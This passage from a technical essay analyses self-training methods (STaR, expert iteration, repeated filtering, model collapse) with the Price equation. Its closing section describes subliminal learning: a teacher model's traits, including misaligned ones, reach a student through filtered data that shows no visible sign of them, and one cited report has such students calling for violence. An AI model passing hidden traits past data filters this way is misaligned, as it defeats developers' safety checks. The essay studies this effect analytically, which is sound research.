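| STaR with the hint step | 72.5% | 10.7% |

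Most of the gain over the untrained model came without hints. The hint step added 3.7 points on CommonsenseQA and only 0.6 on GSM8K.

### What the correct-answer filter selects

In the output account, step 2 is an unusual kind of selection. The model writes one rationale per question and nearly always picks its most probable next word, so the filter can only keep or drop each question, not choose between different rationales for it.

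In the last round on CommonsenseQA, the model solved 78.2% of the training questions without a hint. The filter raised the share of correct answers to 100%, a selection term of about +0.22 for correctness. If we group the rationales by question, all of this selection is between questions. The filter changed which questions the student was trained on, and any improvement over the generator on a particular question is part of the learning shift.

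Newer versions of STaR do select within questions. In *Off-Policy Merging Beats On-Policy Self-Distillation for Continual Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Raghunathan (2026) applied STaR to models including Qwen3-1.7B. They sampled up to 32 attempts at each hard math problem and kept one verified attempt for each problem solved. If the model succeeds once in 32 tries, successful attempts are 32 times as common in the training data for that problem as in the model's own output.

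The filter checks answers, so its effect on the quality of reasoning depends on how often bad reasoning leads to a correct answer. Suppose half of a model's rationales are sound, and 90% of the sound ones end correctly. Sound rationales would make up 82% of the kept set on five-option questions, where unsound ones might reach the correct answer by luck 20% of the time, but only 64% on yes-or-no questions, where unsound ones would do so half the time. Zelikman and colleagues warn that tasks with a high chance of guessing correctly produce many poor rationales. They also made the model's word choices more random to get more varied attempts, but the resulting models were worse because more of the correct answers came with incorrect reasoning.

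Developers can check part of the process as well as the answer. In *Never Stop Thinking*, the first round of filtering accepted correct answers to multi-step questions even if the agent had searched only once, and the student learned the shortcut of searching once. The researchers then required at least two tool calls for such questions.

### Rationales written with a hint

The hint step is harder to classify because it adds rationales that weren't among the outputs first filtered. Zelikman and colleagues describe rationales that assert the answer without justifying it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 rationales, one per question, and 30 are assertions of this kind. Of the 60 rationales that reach the correct answer, 12 are assertions. The model then retries the other 40 questions with hints and gets 30 right, with 15 assertions among them. The training set has 27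 assertions out of 90, so the average trait score, with assertions scored 1 and other rationales 0, is 0.30, the same as at the start.

The filter alone lowered the score from 0.30 to 0.20, a selection term of −0.10. The hinted rationales raised it again, but how they enter the equation depends on what we count as their ancestors. We could treat each hinted rationale as a rewrite of the failed one for the same question, though this ancestry seems artificial because the model never sees the failed rationale when it writes the new one. If 12 of the 30 replaced rationales were assertions, this treatment gives a selection term of −0.033 and a transmission term of +0.033.

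The hinted rationales may be better described as having no ancestors among the original 100, like immigrants in a biological population. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, derived an equation that allows any pattern of causal connections between ancestors and descendants. It covers migration and has the Price equation as a special case. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* notes that Frank later presented a simplified version in which some descendants have no ancestor.

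We can get an equation with these properties by counting links. Draw a link from each ancestor to each of its descendants. Let *c* be an ancestor's number of links divided by the average for ancestors, and let *d* be a descendant's number of links divided by the average for descendants. Averaged over links, the ancestors' trait score is z̄ + Cov(c, z), and the descendants' is z̄′ + Cov(d, z′). The difference between these two is the average change along a link, so

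Δz̄ = Cov(c, z) + (average of Δz over links) − Cov(d, z′)

If every descendant has exactly one ancestor, *d* is always 1 and the last term is zero. The remaining terms form the Price equation, with *c* as relative fitness. In the example, the first term is −0.10, the second is zero because the kept rationales are unchanged, and the last contributes +0.10. The filter's effect stays in the selection term, and the effect of the hinted rationales appears separately in the last term.

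There is also an argument that hints are a cheap form of selection. Zelikman and colleagues describe the hint step as drawing a rationale *r* from p(r | x, y), the distribution of rationales given both the question *x* and the correct answer *y*. By Bayes' rule,

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r)/p(y | x)

The right side is the model's ordinary distribution of rationales, reweighted by how likely each one is to end in the correct answer. Filtering an unlimited number of attempts would produce the same distribution. If hints worked exactly like this, any hinted rationale would eventually have appeared among the attempts that pass the filter.

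Putting the answer in the prompt doesn't guarantee this distribution, because the model may be more likely to assert an answer it has already seen. Suppose 50% of the rationales kept for the 30 questions solved with hints are assertions, but only 30% would have been with unlimited attempts without hints, filtered for correctness. The extra 20 percentage points come from the hint, not from selection for correctness. Since these rationales are a third of the training set, the hint raises the proportion of assertions in the set by about 0.067.

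The same concern applies to newer methods. One method that Wu and colleagues tested, Pedagogical RL, generates reasoning traces from known solutions, so it can cover problems that the model never solves unaided. In a related method, the teacher is a copy of the model that can see the solution. Wu and colleagues cite evidence from this method that information about the solution can leak into the teacher's reasoning and that the student may explore less.

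### A student with two ancestors

From the second round on, STaR's student has two ancestors. The latest model generates the student's training data, and the original model provides its starting weights. Zelikman and colleagues restart from the original model each round to avoid overfitting.

Suppose the original model is deferential 30% of the time, and the generator and student score 40% and 56%, as in the running example. The change is +0.16 when measured from the generator and +0.26 when measured from the original model. If the starting population includes both the original model and the generator, their average is 0.35 and the change is +0.21.

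In the model account, we have to divide this +0.21 between selection and transmission. If we credit the generator with the whole student, the selection term is +0.05 and the transmission term is +0.16. If we credit the original model instead, the terms are −0.05 and +0.26. In the link equation, each ancestor has one link, so there is no selection, and the average change over the two links is +0.21.

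None of these equations can determine how much each ancestor contributed. A student trained for zero steps would be a copy of the original model, whatever its training data contained. With longer training, the data would normally matter more. STaR usually began with 40 training steps and increased the number by 20% each round, so the tenth round had about 206. The generator's influence therefore probably grew each round. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* derives a version of the equation that allows partial membership in the sets of ancestors and descendants, and it lists knowledge transfer from teachers to students among its applications. A developer would still have to choose the size of each share.

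The output account avoids this problem because the starting weights affect only the learning shift. The problem remains in the probability-ratio account, where the selection term is +0.26 with the original model's probabilities in the denominator but +0.16 with the generator's.

Models trained with recent methods can have more complicated ancestry. Wu and colleagues fine-tune an earlier checkpoint, which they call the donor, and add a scaled version of its weight change to the fully trained model. With STaR data, the fully trained model supplies both the data and most of the final weights, while the donor shapes the update. In their self-improvement experiments, this method roughly doubled performance on held-out hard problems. Scaling the update changes the learning shift but not the filter's selection term, because the kept data are the same.

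The final model in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* has another kind of ancestry, with two ancestors that both supplied weights. After retraining the model on filtered outputs, the developers made two specialized versions of it using different types of reward, then merged their weights into one model.

### Which questions reach the student

Keeping every correct answer favors easy questions, and *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) shows how large the effect can be. Qwen3-4B-Base made 192 attempts at each of 100 problems, which involved carrying out a series of operations on a range of integers, such as filtering and then counting them. Thirty-four of the problems were hard, meaning that the model had solved them at most once in eight earlier attempts. After removing duplicates, the filter kept 7,961 correct attempts, of which only 595 (7.5%) were for hard problems.

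Keeping one answer per solved problem would have prevented most of this shift. The model solved 95 of the 100 problems. If the five unsolved ones were all hard, as seems likely, hard problems would have supplied 29 of the 95 answers, or about 31%. In the output account, the selection term for coming from a hard problem is about −0.27 when the developer keeps every correct answer and −0.03 when the developer keeps one per solved problem.

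STaR keeps at most one rationale per question, so its remaining problem is that some questions drop out. The hint step brings some of them back. On CommonsenseQA, it raised the share of training questions in use from 69.7% to 86.7%. On GSM8K, the share rose only from 25.0% to 28.7%, and hinted rationales accounted for just 0.5 points of the total. Recovering so few questions may be why the hint step helped much less on GSM8K, although two datasets aren't enough to tell.

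Chaudhry's main experiment compared rejection-sampling fine-tuning with GRPO, which also learns from failed attempts. On 73 problems that the original model sometimes solved, the filter kept about 47% of the attempts, so the selection term for correctness was about +0.53. But the student answered 66.9% of new test problems correctly, compared with 67.3% for the original model and 77.8% for GRPO. Three rounds of filtering with fresh attempts reached 70.1%, closing about 30% of the gap to GRPO.

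When the models sampled their answers at random instead of choosing the most probable words, filtering did raise accuracy, from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%, depending on the training problems. However, rewarding a model just for stating an explicit final answer raised the same measure to 60.3% in a single run, so better formatting may explain the improvement. Chaudhry tested only one base model and one type of task, but the results show that a large selection term for correctness doesn't guarantee a much more accurate student.

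### Does tree search pick moves or make them?

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration, which later inspired STaR. The paper applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network (the apprentice) plays against itself to produce positions. In each position, a tree search (the expert) runs 10,000 simulated games, favoring moves that have done well so far.

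The network guides the search by adding a bonus to the moves it assigns high probability. The bonus shrinks as a move accumulates simulations, so a high initial probability isn't enough to keep the search on a move that keeps losing. A new network then learns to match the share of simulations each move received, and it guides the next search.

For a single position, the search seems to be selection. The network gives every legal move some probability, and the search doesn't add any moves to the list. It only changes their relative weights. If legal moves are the population, we can define a move's relative fitness as its share of the simulations divided by the probability the network gave it. Here is an invented example with three moves:

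| Move | Network's probability | Share of simulations | Relative fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | 14.00 |

If C is the only defensive move, the selection term for defensiveness is +0.65. If the new network then plays C 55% of the time, the learning shift is −0.15.

It would be hard to select C this strongly by filtering sampled moves. Four draws from the network would include C only about 19% of the time, and an output's relative fitness under best-of-*n* can't exceed *n*. The search, by contrast, simulates every move available in the current position at least once, however low the probability the network assigns it.

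The search counts as transmission if the population is the moves the network would have played, one per position, because the search replaces each move with one of its own and every position still contributes one move. Treating all legal moves as the population seems more natural here, because the new network learns from the share of each move, not just from a single replacement.

Describing the search as selection is less informative for longer plans. If the network gives each move in a six-move plan a probability of 5%, the chance of sampling the whole plan is one in 64 million. The plan is technically in the population from the start, but no realistic amount of sampling would find it. Anthony and colleagues point out that search can find strong sequences far from the network's own policy.

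The same applies to language models, which give some probability to almost any text. It makes sense to call a step picking if a developer could have found the same output with a feasible number of samples. By that standard, filtering was still picking in Chaudhry's experiment, because the original model solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once when given 64 attempts at each.

Anthony and colleagues also compared two ways of learning from the same search. One network learned only the move the search finally chose, so every other move had a fitness of zero. The other learned each move's share of the simulations. They predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on the shares was about 50 Elo points stronger (Elo is a rating system based on game results). The shares preserved information about when two moves were nearly equally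 good, which a filter that keeps only the winner discards.

The network's ancestry depends on the version of the method. In the basic version, the researchers reset the weights before each round of training, so the new network inherits only from the data. Another version pools the data from every round, which gives the new network many ancestors.

The model account treats all of this as transmission as long as each network has one successor. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used an independently developed version of expert iteration, added a step that counts as selection. Its developers replaced the old expert only if the new one beat it. Only one of the two models supplied the next round's data, so the other had a fitness of zero. Anthony and colleagues didn't find such a test necessary for Hex.

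### Choosing an output and altering it

In the output account, a step is selection if it changes how often existing outputs appear in the training data, and transmission if it changes the outputs themselves. A kept output can count as its own descendant. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* also allows this for biological individuals that survive from one time to the next.

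Editing and filtering can raise the average equally but leave different questions in the training data. If 60 of 100 answers are correct, a human reviewer who corrects the other 40 keeps every question, while a filter that discards them loses the questions the model got wrong.

Reviewers often discard some answers and rewrite others. Suppose a reviewer starts with the running example's 40 deferential answers and 60 others, discards 20 of the others, and rewrites 10 of the 40 others that remain to make them deferential. The original versions of the 80 surviving answers average 0.50, up from 0.40 for all 100, so the selection term is +0.10. Rewriting raises the average to 0.625, so the transmission term is +0.125. To separate the two terms, the developer has to save the original version of each edited answer.

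Developers can also have a model do the editing. For one experiment in *Never Stop Thinking*, a Claude model regenerated the assistant's turns in 300 conversations, with instructions to think briefly but say every important point aloud. If each new turn descends from the one it replaced, the rewriting model is another ancestor of the student, and the change belongs to the transmission term even if the new turns resemble ones that a filter would have chosen.

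A single data pipeline can combine selection and transmission. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* reports removing malformed samples from its navigation data, shortening repetitive action sequences, and rebalancing the examples of turning and stopping. Removing and rebalancing samples are selection, while shortening them is transmission.

A developer can change an output's trait score by changing its prompt, without editing the output's text. An answer that begins "You're right" may be deferential if the user has just stated an opinion, but not if the user has only corrected a typo. Slinko and colleagues describe an earlier method that divides long runs into segments and writes a new task for each segment. STaR also changes the prompt when it removes the hint after the model has written the rationale. For traits that depend on the prompt, the member of the population should be the prompt and output together,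 and changing the prompt can create a transmission term.

### When the step is the unit

As explained earlier, masking bad steps is selection if the population is made up of steps rather than whole runs. We can use data from Slinko and colleagues to make a rough step-level comparison between masking steps and discarding whole runs.

The experiment used 5,000 successful runs and 5,000 failed ones. Its critic model marked 4.1% of the steps in the successful runs as harmful, compared with 7.1% in the failed runs. If both sets had the same number of steps, 5.6% of all steps were harmful. Keeping only the successful runs would lower this to 4.1%. Keeping all the runs but masking the harmful steps in the failed ones would lower it to about 2.1% and leave nearly twice as many steps to learn from. Masking therefore selects more strongly against harmful steps.

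These percentages rely on an imperfect critic. When people labeled 444 steps, the critic found only 28% of those they considered harmful. When Slinko and colleagues also masked the harmful steps in successful runs, the student's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 32.2% to 29.4%, so some of the steps the critic rejected may have been useful.

A masked step stays in the context for later steps, so the student can still learn from it how to recover from a mistake. If the population consists of steps, that effect is part of the learning shift.

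### A length limit that left the habit in place

A filter can target a trait and still leave it almost unchanged. The voice agent in *Never Stop Thinking* tended to talk while the user was still speaking. The researchers sampled four runs for each scenario and kept a run only if, among other conditions, the agent said no more than 120 words before the user finished. They trained on the runs they kept and repeated the process.

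The median number of words spoken too early fell only from 101 to 97. Most of the accepted runs were close to the 120-word limit, so the student learned to talk roughly as much as before. The limit gave a run with 10 early words no advantage over one with 119. In the output account, the selection term for wordiness was small because the accepted runs were nearly as wordy as the rest.

The same filter had a much larger effect on another habit, speaking private reasoning aloud. It rejected any run in which the agent did this, and the share of runs with the problem fell from 61% to 26%. A similarly strict rule against talking early would have rejected 755 of 762 otherwise acceptable runs, leaving almost no training data. The researchers suggest a tighter word limit, or training on pairs of correct runs that differ in how much the agent talks.

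### The steps under each account

The table applies to traits that a fixed prompt and text determine, and to a single generator except where it mentions competing models. In the probability-ratio account, a step counts only to the extent that it changes what the student writes.

| Step | Output account | Model account | Probability-ratio account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep rationales with correct answers | Selection | Transmission | Selection |
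| Add rationales written with a hint | Separate term for outputs without ancestors, or transmission if they replace failed rationales | Transmission | Selection |
| Retrain from the original model | Transmission, through the learning shift | Depends on how much of the student each ancestor gets | Selection, with a size that depends on the model used for comparison |
| Use search to reweight legal moves | Selection | Transmission | Selection |
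| Train a network to imitate the search | Transmission, through the learning shift | Transmission | Selection |
| Keep the better of two competing models | No separate entry | Selection | Selection, if the model in use changes |
| Edit or rewrite outputs | Transmission | Transmission | Selection |
| Mask harmful steps | Selection among steps, or transmission within runs | Transmission | Selection |
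| Keep all correct answers, favoring easy prompts | Selection between prompts | Transmission | Selection, if answers to the test prompts change |

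## What happens when filtering is repeated over many rounds?

A developer can train a student on filtered outputs, filter that student's outputs, train another student on those, and so on. If the filter favors deference in every round, the model might end up always deferring, or it might stop changing after a few rounds even though the filter still favors deference just as strongly. The outcome depends mostly on what fine-tuning does between rounds.

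### When each student copies its data exactly

Suppose that every student writes each output exactly as often as it appears in the kept data, so there is no learning shift. Let Pₜ(y) be the probability of output *y* after *t* rounds, and let the acceptance probability a(y) stay the same throughout. Each round multiplies an output's probability by its relative fitness:

Pₜ₊₁(y) = Pₜ(y)a(y)/Eₜ(a)

The average acceptance probability, Eₜ(a), is the same for every output, so it doesn't affect how common one output is relative to another. Applying the rule *t* times therefore makes Pₜ(y) proportional to

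P₀(y) × a(y)ᵗ

In the running example, the acceptance probabilities are 0.75 and 0.50, so each round multiplies the odds of a deferential output by 1.5.

| Round | Deference before filtering | Deference after filtering | Selection term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.100 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.100 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | +0.092 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.77 | +0.079 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.97 | +0.012 |

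The filter favors deference just as much in round 10 as in round 1, but the selection term is smaller. The covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks because few non-deferential outputs are left to remove.

Two rounds bring deference to 0.60, the same as one round with two independent reviewers. With exact copying, *t* rounds are equivalent to a single round in which each output has to pass the filter *t* times. A deterministic test suite accepts each output with probability 0 or 1. These probabilities don't change when raised to a power, so with exact copying a second round of the same tests would remove nothing. Real students still write some incorrect answers, which later rounds can remove.

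Best-of-*n* behaves differently because the outputs being compared improve from round to round. One round changes F(r), the fraction of outputs with a reward of *r* or less, to F(r)ⁿ. Two rounds of best-of-4 are therefore equivalent to one round of best-of-16.

With soft weighting, *t* rounds have the same effect as one round with *b* divided by *t*. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows this for a model of image generators that learn from the pictures users pick. A user sees *K* pictures and picks one, with probability proportional to exp(r). As *K* grows, a round approaches soft weighting with *b* equal to 1. In that limit, the generator after *t* rounds matches the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength 1/t for moving away from the original model. The effective penalty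 therefore weakens with every round, even though the settings stay the same.

### Running out of variety

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the average of exp(r) rises each round by at least a fixed multiple of the variance of exp(r). The Price equation gives a similar result if we take acceptance probability, *a*, as the trait. The covariance of *a* with itself is its variance, so the selection term is Var(a)/E(a). In the first round of the running example this is 0.015/0.6 = 0.025, and the average acceptance probability rises from 0.600 to 0.625. Once all the surviving outputs have the same acceptance probability, the variance is zero and selection stops.

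Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, which is mainly about firms and other institutions, argue that this halt is typical of subset selection. Unless some other process supplies new firms, successive waves of bankruptcies shrink the set until one or none remains. They contrast this with "generative selection", in which the members of a population replicate. Because the copies are imperfect, each cycle also creates new variation, so the process can in principle continue indefinitely.

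Repeated training has features of both. If a developer repeatedly filtered the same 100 answers, about 60 would remain after one round, 37 or 38 after two, and two after ten. Training a student and sampling from it restores the number of outputs, but it restores variety only if the student writes answers that were not in its training data. If the student copied exactly, selection would halt as it does in subset selection, even though each round produced a fresh batch.

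Suppose outputs have quality scores that are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the filter keeps the better half in each round. If each student copies the kept outputs exactly, the mean rises to 58.0, 62.7 and 66.5 over three rounds. If each student instead spreads its outputs around the kept mean with the original standard deviation of 10, the mean rises to 58, 66 and 74. In this model the mean score can keep rising without limit, unlike deference, which has a maximum of 1.

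A continuing rise in the invented score is not necessarily an improvement, either, because the score measures quality only if the filter selects for quality. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that a wolverine that killed the fastest reindeer would be selecting just as much as one that killed the slowest.

### A filter that acts every round while the model stays the same

Now suppose that the students don't copy exactly. Each one ends up a quarter of the way from the average of its training data to a default of 0.20:

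student's score = 0.75 × kept average + 0.25 × 0.20

The teacher scores 0.40, the filter raises the average to 0.50, and the first student scores 0.425. The next three students score 0.444, 0.459 and 0.470, and the scores settle at 0.50. From then on, the filter raises the average from 0.50 to 0.60 in each round and fine-tuning brings it back to 0.50, so the output account has a selection term of +0.10 and a learning shift of −0.10. This resembles mutation–selection balance in biology, where a harmful gene persists because mutation creates new copies as fast as selection removes them.

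In the model account, the selection and transmission terms are both zero here because teacher and student have the same score. The terms are also zero in the probability-ratio account, because deferential outputs are as common after training as before. Yet the filter is keeping the score from falling. Without it, the next two students would score 0.425 and 0.369, on the way down to 0.20. A developer who tested only the models might miss this and conclude that the filter was neutral.

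A stronger filter raises the balance point. With two independent reviewers, the score would settle at about 0.66, but even a filter that passed only deferential outputs couldn't bring a student's score above 0.80.

The balance depends on a fixed default, which can come from retraining the original model every round, as STaR does. If each student instead starts from the latest model and merely learns its data incompletely, it is pulled back towards its teacher's score. The first student would then score 0.475, a quarter of the way back from 0.50 to 0.40. Later students would continue to climb towards 1, but more slowly than if they learned their data completely.

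### What the filter favors and what the learner expects

The following table gives the long-run average for a model that starts at 0.40. It ignores chance.

| | Students copy exactly | Students move a quarter of the way to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Filter from the running example | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Published theory covers two of these cases in more general form. Ferbach and colleagues proved that a generator trained only on curated outputs converges on the highest-reward outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the original model. The proof requires that users' preferences stay fixed, that the generator can represent any distribution, and that the original model gives the highest-reward outputs some probability.

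Some experiments support this. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes repeatedly training an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When simulated users preferred airplanes, the generator produced more and more of them.

The case with no filter and a fixed default resembles a result about language evolution. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyzed chains in which each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. Each learner combines the language data they hear with a prior, which is the probability they assigned to each possible language before hearing any. Over many generations, the chain converges on the prior, whatever language it began with.

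The quarter-step student could be a learner of this kind. Suppose its prior is worth 20 imaginary outputs, of which 4 are deferential. After seeing 60 kept outputs, 30 of them deferential, it estimates the rate of deference as (30 + 4)/(60 + 20) = 0.425, the same as the first student's score above. With 60 unfiltered outputs per round, each new learner would reduce the remaining difference from the prior by a quarter on average, leaving about 6% of it after ten rounds.

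It is uncertain how well this describes language models. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) relies on the convergence result to estimate a model's priors, but warns that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners. A model's default level of deference may therefore depend on the prompts, the training procedure and the other data, rather than being a single number like 0.20.

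### When the filter changes too

If the filter's acceptance probabilities change between rounds, the formula for exact copying uses a different one for each round, so after *t* rounds an output's probability is proportional to P₀(y) × a₁(y) × a₂(y) × … × aₜ(y). The outcome then depends on why the acceptance probabilities change.

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied the case where users' tastes drift towards whatever the model currently produces. When the training data consist only of curated outputs, almost any output can come to dominate if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's probabilities and the users' preferences. The model then has no fixed standard to converge on, and an accidental early lead can determine which output users come to prefer.

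Wei and colleagues proved that adding a large enough share of fixed reference data in every round makes the model and its users converge on the same result, wherever they start.

Reference data can produce the same numbers as a learner's default. Suppose that three-quarters of each training set consists of kept outputs and one-quarter consists of reference texts, 20% of which are deferential. A student that copies this mixture exactly will also settle at 0.50. Because the student matches its training data, the −0.10 in each round comes from the reference texts rather than from a learning shift. These texts have no ancestors among the teacher's outputs, so their effect belongs in the separate term used for STaR's hinted rationales in the link equation. A developer can distinguish the two cases by measuring the full training set, which averages 0.50 if reference texts cause the change and 0.60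 if the learner's default does.

### Training on unfiltered outputs

The table above gives 0.40 as the long-run average for exact copying without a filter. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, proved a related result for models that learn by gradient steps. In iterative self-distillation, a model repeatedly trains on its own unfiltered outputs, and its expected parameters after each update equal its parameters before that update.

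The proof uses the fact that probabilities sum to 1. Training on an output *y* moves the parameters in the direction that raises ln P(y) fastest. This direction is the gradient ∇ln P(y), which equals ∇P(y)/P(y). Averaging over the model's own outputs gives

Σ P(y) × ∇P(y)/P(y) = ∇Σ P(y) = ∇1 = 0

A filter weights each output in this sum by its acceptance probability. The sum becomes ∇E(a), so the average update moves towards outputs that the filter accepts. If every output has the same acceptance probability, as in a lottery, the sum is zero again.

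The result covers a fixed prompt with a finite set of possible responses, and it requires plain gradient steps on outputs freshly drawn from the current model. Many developers instead use an optimizer such as AdamW, which rescales the steps, and go through the same outputs several times. After the first update, the remaining outputs come from an older version of the model, and the proof no longer applies.

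Even under these conditions, the expected output probabilities stay only approximately the same, with an error proportional to the square of the step size. The expected learning shift for deference is therefore close to zero when the steps are small. This doesn't contradict Griffiths and Kalish, because each update starts from the current model, so there is no fixed prior to return to.

Variety can still decline. Huang and colleagues measured it by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many outputs. They proved that expected entropy falls if entropy is a concave function along every possible update. Concavity means that a random step one way loses more entropy than the opposite step gains. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on grade-school math problems, entropy rose after some updates and fell after others, but it trended downward over the long run. The experiments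 used a single random seed, so they illustrate the theorem but don't show how often its condition holds.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, describe a result for a simpler version of this process, a loop with no outside data, in which the model ends up producing a single outcome. The chance that it settles on a given outcome equals that outcome's initial probability. If the only outcomes are deference and its absence, and deference starts at 0.40, then 40% of such loops would end in a model that always defers and 60% in one that never does. The average rate of deference across all the loops would stay at 0.40, but each model would lose all its variety. With 60 outputs per round and exact copying, the expected value of p(1 − p) halves in about 41 rounds, so a filter added later would have correspondingly less variation to select from.

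### Ten generations of two language models

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) compared filtered and unfiltered training over ten generations, using LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, both small by current standards. In each generation, the latest model wrote 50,000 continuations of short prompts. They then fine-tuned the original base model on the continuations they kept, so only the data connected one generation to the next. They ran each condition with five random seeds.

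The researchers used three conditions, keeping every passage, a random 70%, or the best 70% as scored by LLaMA-2-13B, a larger model. The scores measured how well a reader could answer questions from the passage, whether its claims were consistent, and how well a summary preserved its meaning.

Their main measure was compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings also have similar grammatical structures. The score is a correlation across pairs of sentences. Human-written text averaged 0.43. The results for LLaMA-2-7B were as follows:

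| Generation | No filter | Best 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

With a random 70%, the score in generation 10 was 0.33, statistically indistinguishable from the unfiltered result. Accuracy on COGS, a test of whether models can handle new combinations of familiar parts, followed the same pattern. Without a filter, it rose from 0.34 to 0.39 and then fell to 0.21, but with the quality filter it was 0.41 in generation 10. Results for Mistral-7B were similar, with compositionality at 0.47 in generation 10 under the quality filter.

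The quality filter was fairly lenient. It kept the best 70%, which gives a selection intensity of only 0.50 if the scores were normally distributed, compared with 0.80 for keeping the best half. Applying the filter in every generation was enough to prevent the decline. The effect also held with an evaluator from a different model family, so a preference for LLaMA-like text probably doesn't explain it.

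Guo and colleagues call the random 70% "a generic selection pressure", but it isn't selection by Price's definition because the picking is random. Hodgson and Knudsen also use the term loosely when they count an avalanche that kills reindeer at random as an example of subset selection. The wording matters because it affects what one expects to find. Guo and colleagues predicted that random filtering would partly slow the decline. In the output account, a random cut has an expected selection term of zero, so it only shrinks the training set. The compositionality scores fit the output account better, although five seeds could miss a small difference.

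It is harder to say how much of the quality filter's effect was selection. The compositionality score compares pairs of sentences across a collection. Because it isn't an average of scores for individual passages, the output account can't divide a change in it into selection and transmission. The model account can use the score as a trait of each model's writing, but then the whole change is transmission.

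Verb forms are easier to analyze, because the measure is the proportion of regular forms (such as "wringed" instead of "wrung"). Without a filter, this proportion rose from 0.64 in generation 1 to 0.87 in generation 10. The output account assigns this whole rise to the learning shift, because there was no filter selection. With the quality filter, the proportion reached only 0.71. Filtering in one generation also changes what all later students learn from, so the difference of 0.16 isn't the filter's selection term. To separate selection from the learning shift, the researchers would need the proportions before and after filtering in every generation.

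Guo and colleagues interpret the unfiltered decline as movement towards the models' prior. To check this, they repeated the experiment with artificial starting text that was already highly regular. Compositionality began at 0.52, rose to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33, close to the 0.31 reached from ordinary starting text. This is consistent with both runs approaching the same endpoint, but scores in the main experiment were still falling in generation 10, so they may not have settled.

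The endpoint also can't simply be the way the base model writes. The base model wrote the generation 1 passages, which scored 0.43. If retraining from the base just pulled each student back towards that behavior, the score shouldn't have fallen to 0.31. Guo and colleagues mean something broader by the prior, which includes a bias towards simple and frequent patterns.

The sampling settings may have contributed to such a bias. The researchers excluded the least probable words and used a temperature of 0.8, which makes probable words even more likely to be chosen. At this temperature, each probability is raised to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25 before rescaling. Suppose a model chooses between two verb forms with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and every student copies its data exactly. The more common form would rise to 62% after one round and about 98% after ten, with no filter and no learning shift.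 A training loop can therefore favor some outputs over others without an explicit filter. Temperature can't explain everything, though, because compositionality also rose and then fell at a temperature of 1.0, with a later peak.

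## Can a trait reach the student when the filter removes every visible sign of it?

Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a GPT-4.1 model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a student trained on those lists started naming the owl as its favorite animal. Even a filter that caught every reference to owls would have rejected none of the lists. If the kept outputs don't show the trait, it is hard to see how selection among them could have produced the trait in the student.

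### Owls in lists of numbers

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes an experiment that starts with a reference model. The researchers turn this model into a teacher with the trait, either by fine-tuning it or by giving it a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. The teacher then continues number sequences, writes code or reasons through problems. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait, and a fresh copy of the reference model, the student, trains on the rest. A control student gets the same training on data from a reference model without the trait. Both students then answer neutral questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

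Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* reports that the owl teacher's student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) instead gives 12% as the rate without this training. It also reports that students of misaligned teachers sometimes called for violence or crime, even after a filter had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

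Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its responses, which kept the numbers but destroyed their order. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that this sharply reduced the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Transfer also failed between models that had started pretraining from different random weights.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues suggests why the shared starting point matters. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, summarize it, one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. A simplified version is easy to derive. Let the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount δ, and let the matrix J describe how the model's output for some prompt changes with its weights. The two models'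 outputs then differ by about Jδ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ. To see whether this change points towards the teacher, multiply it by δ:

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η|Jδ|² ≥ 0

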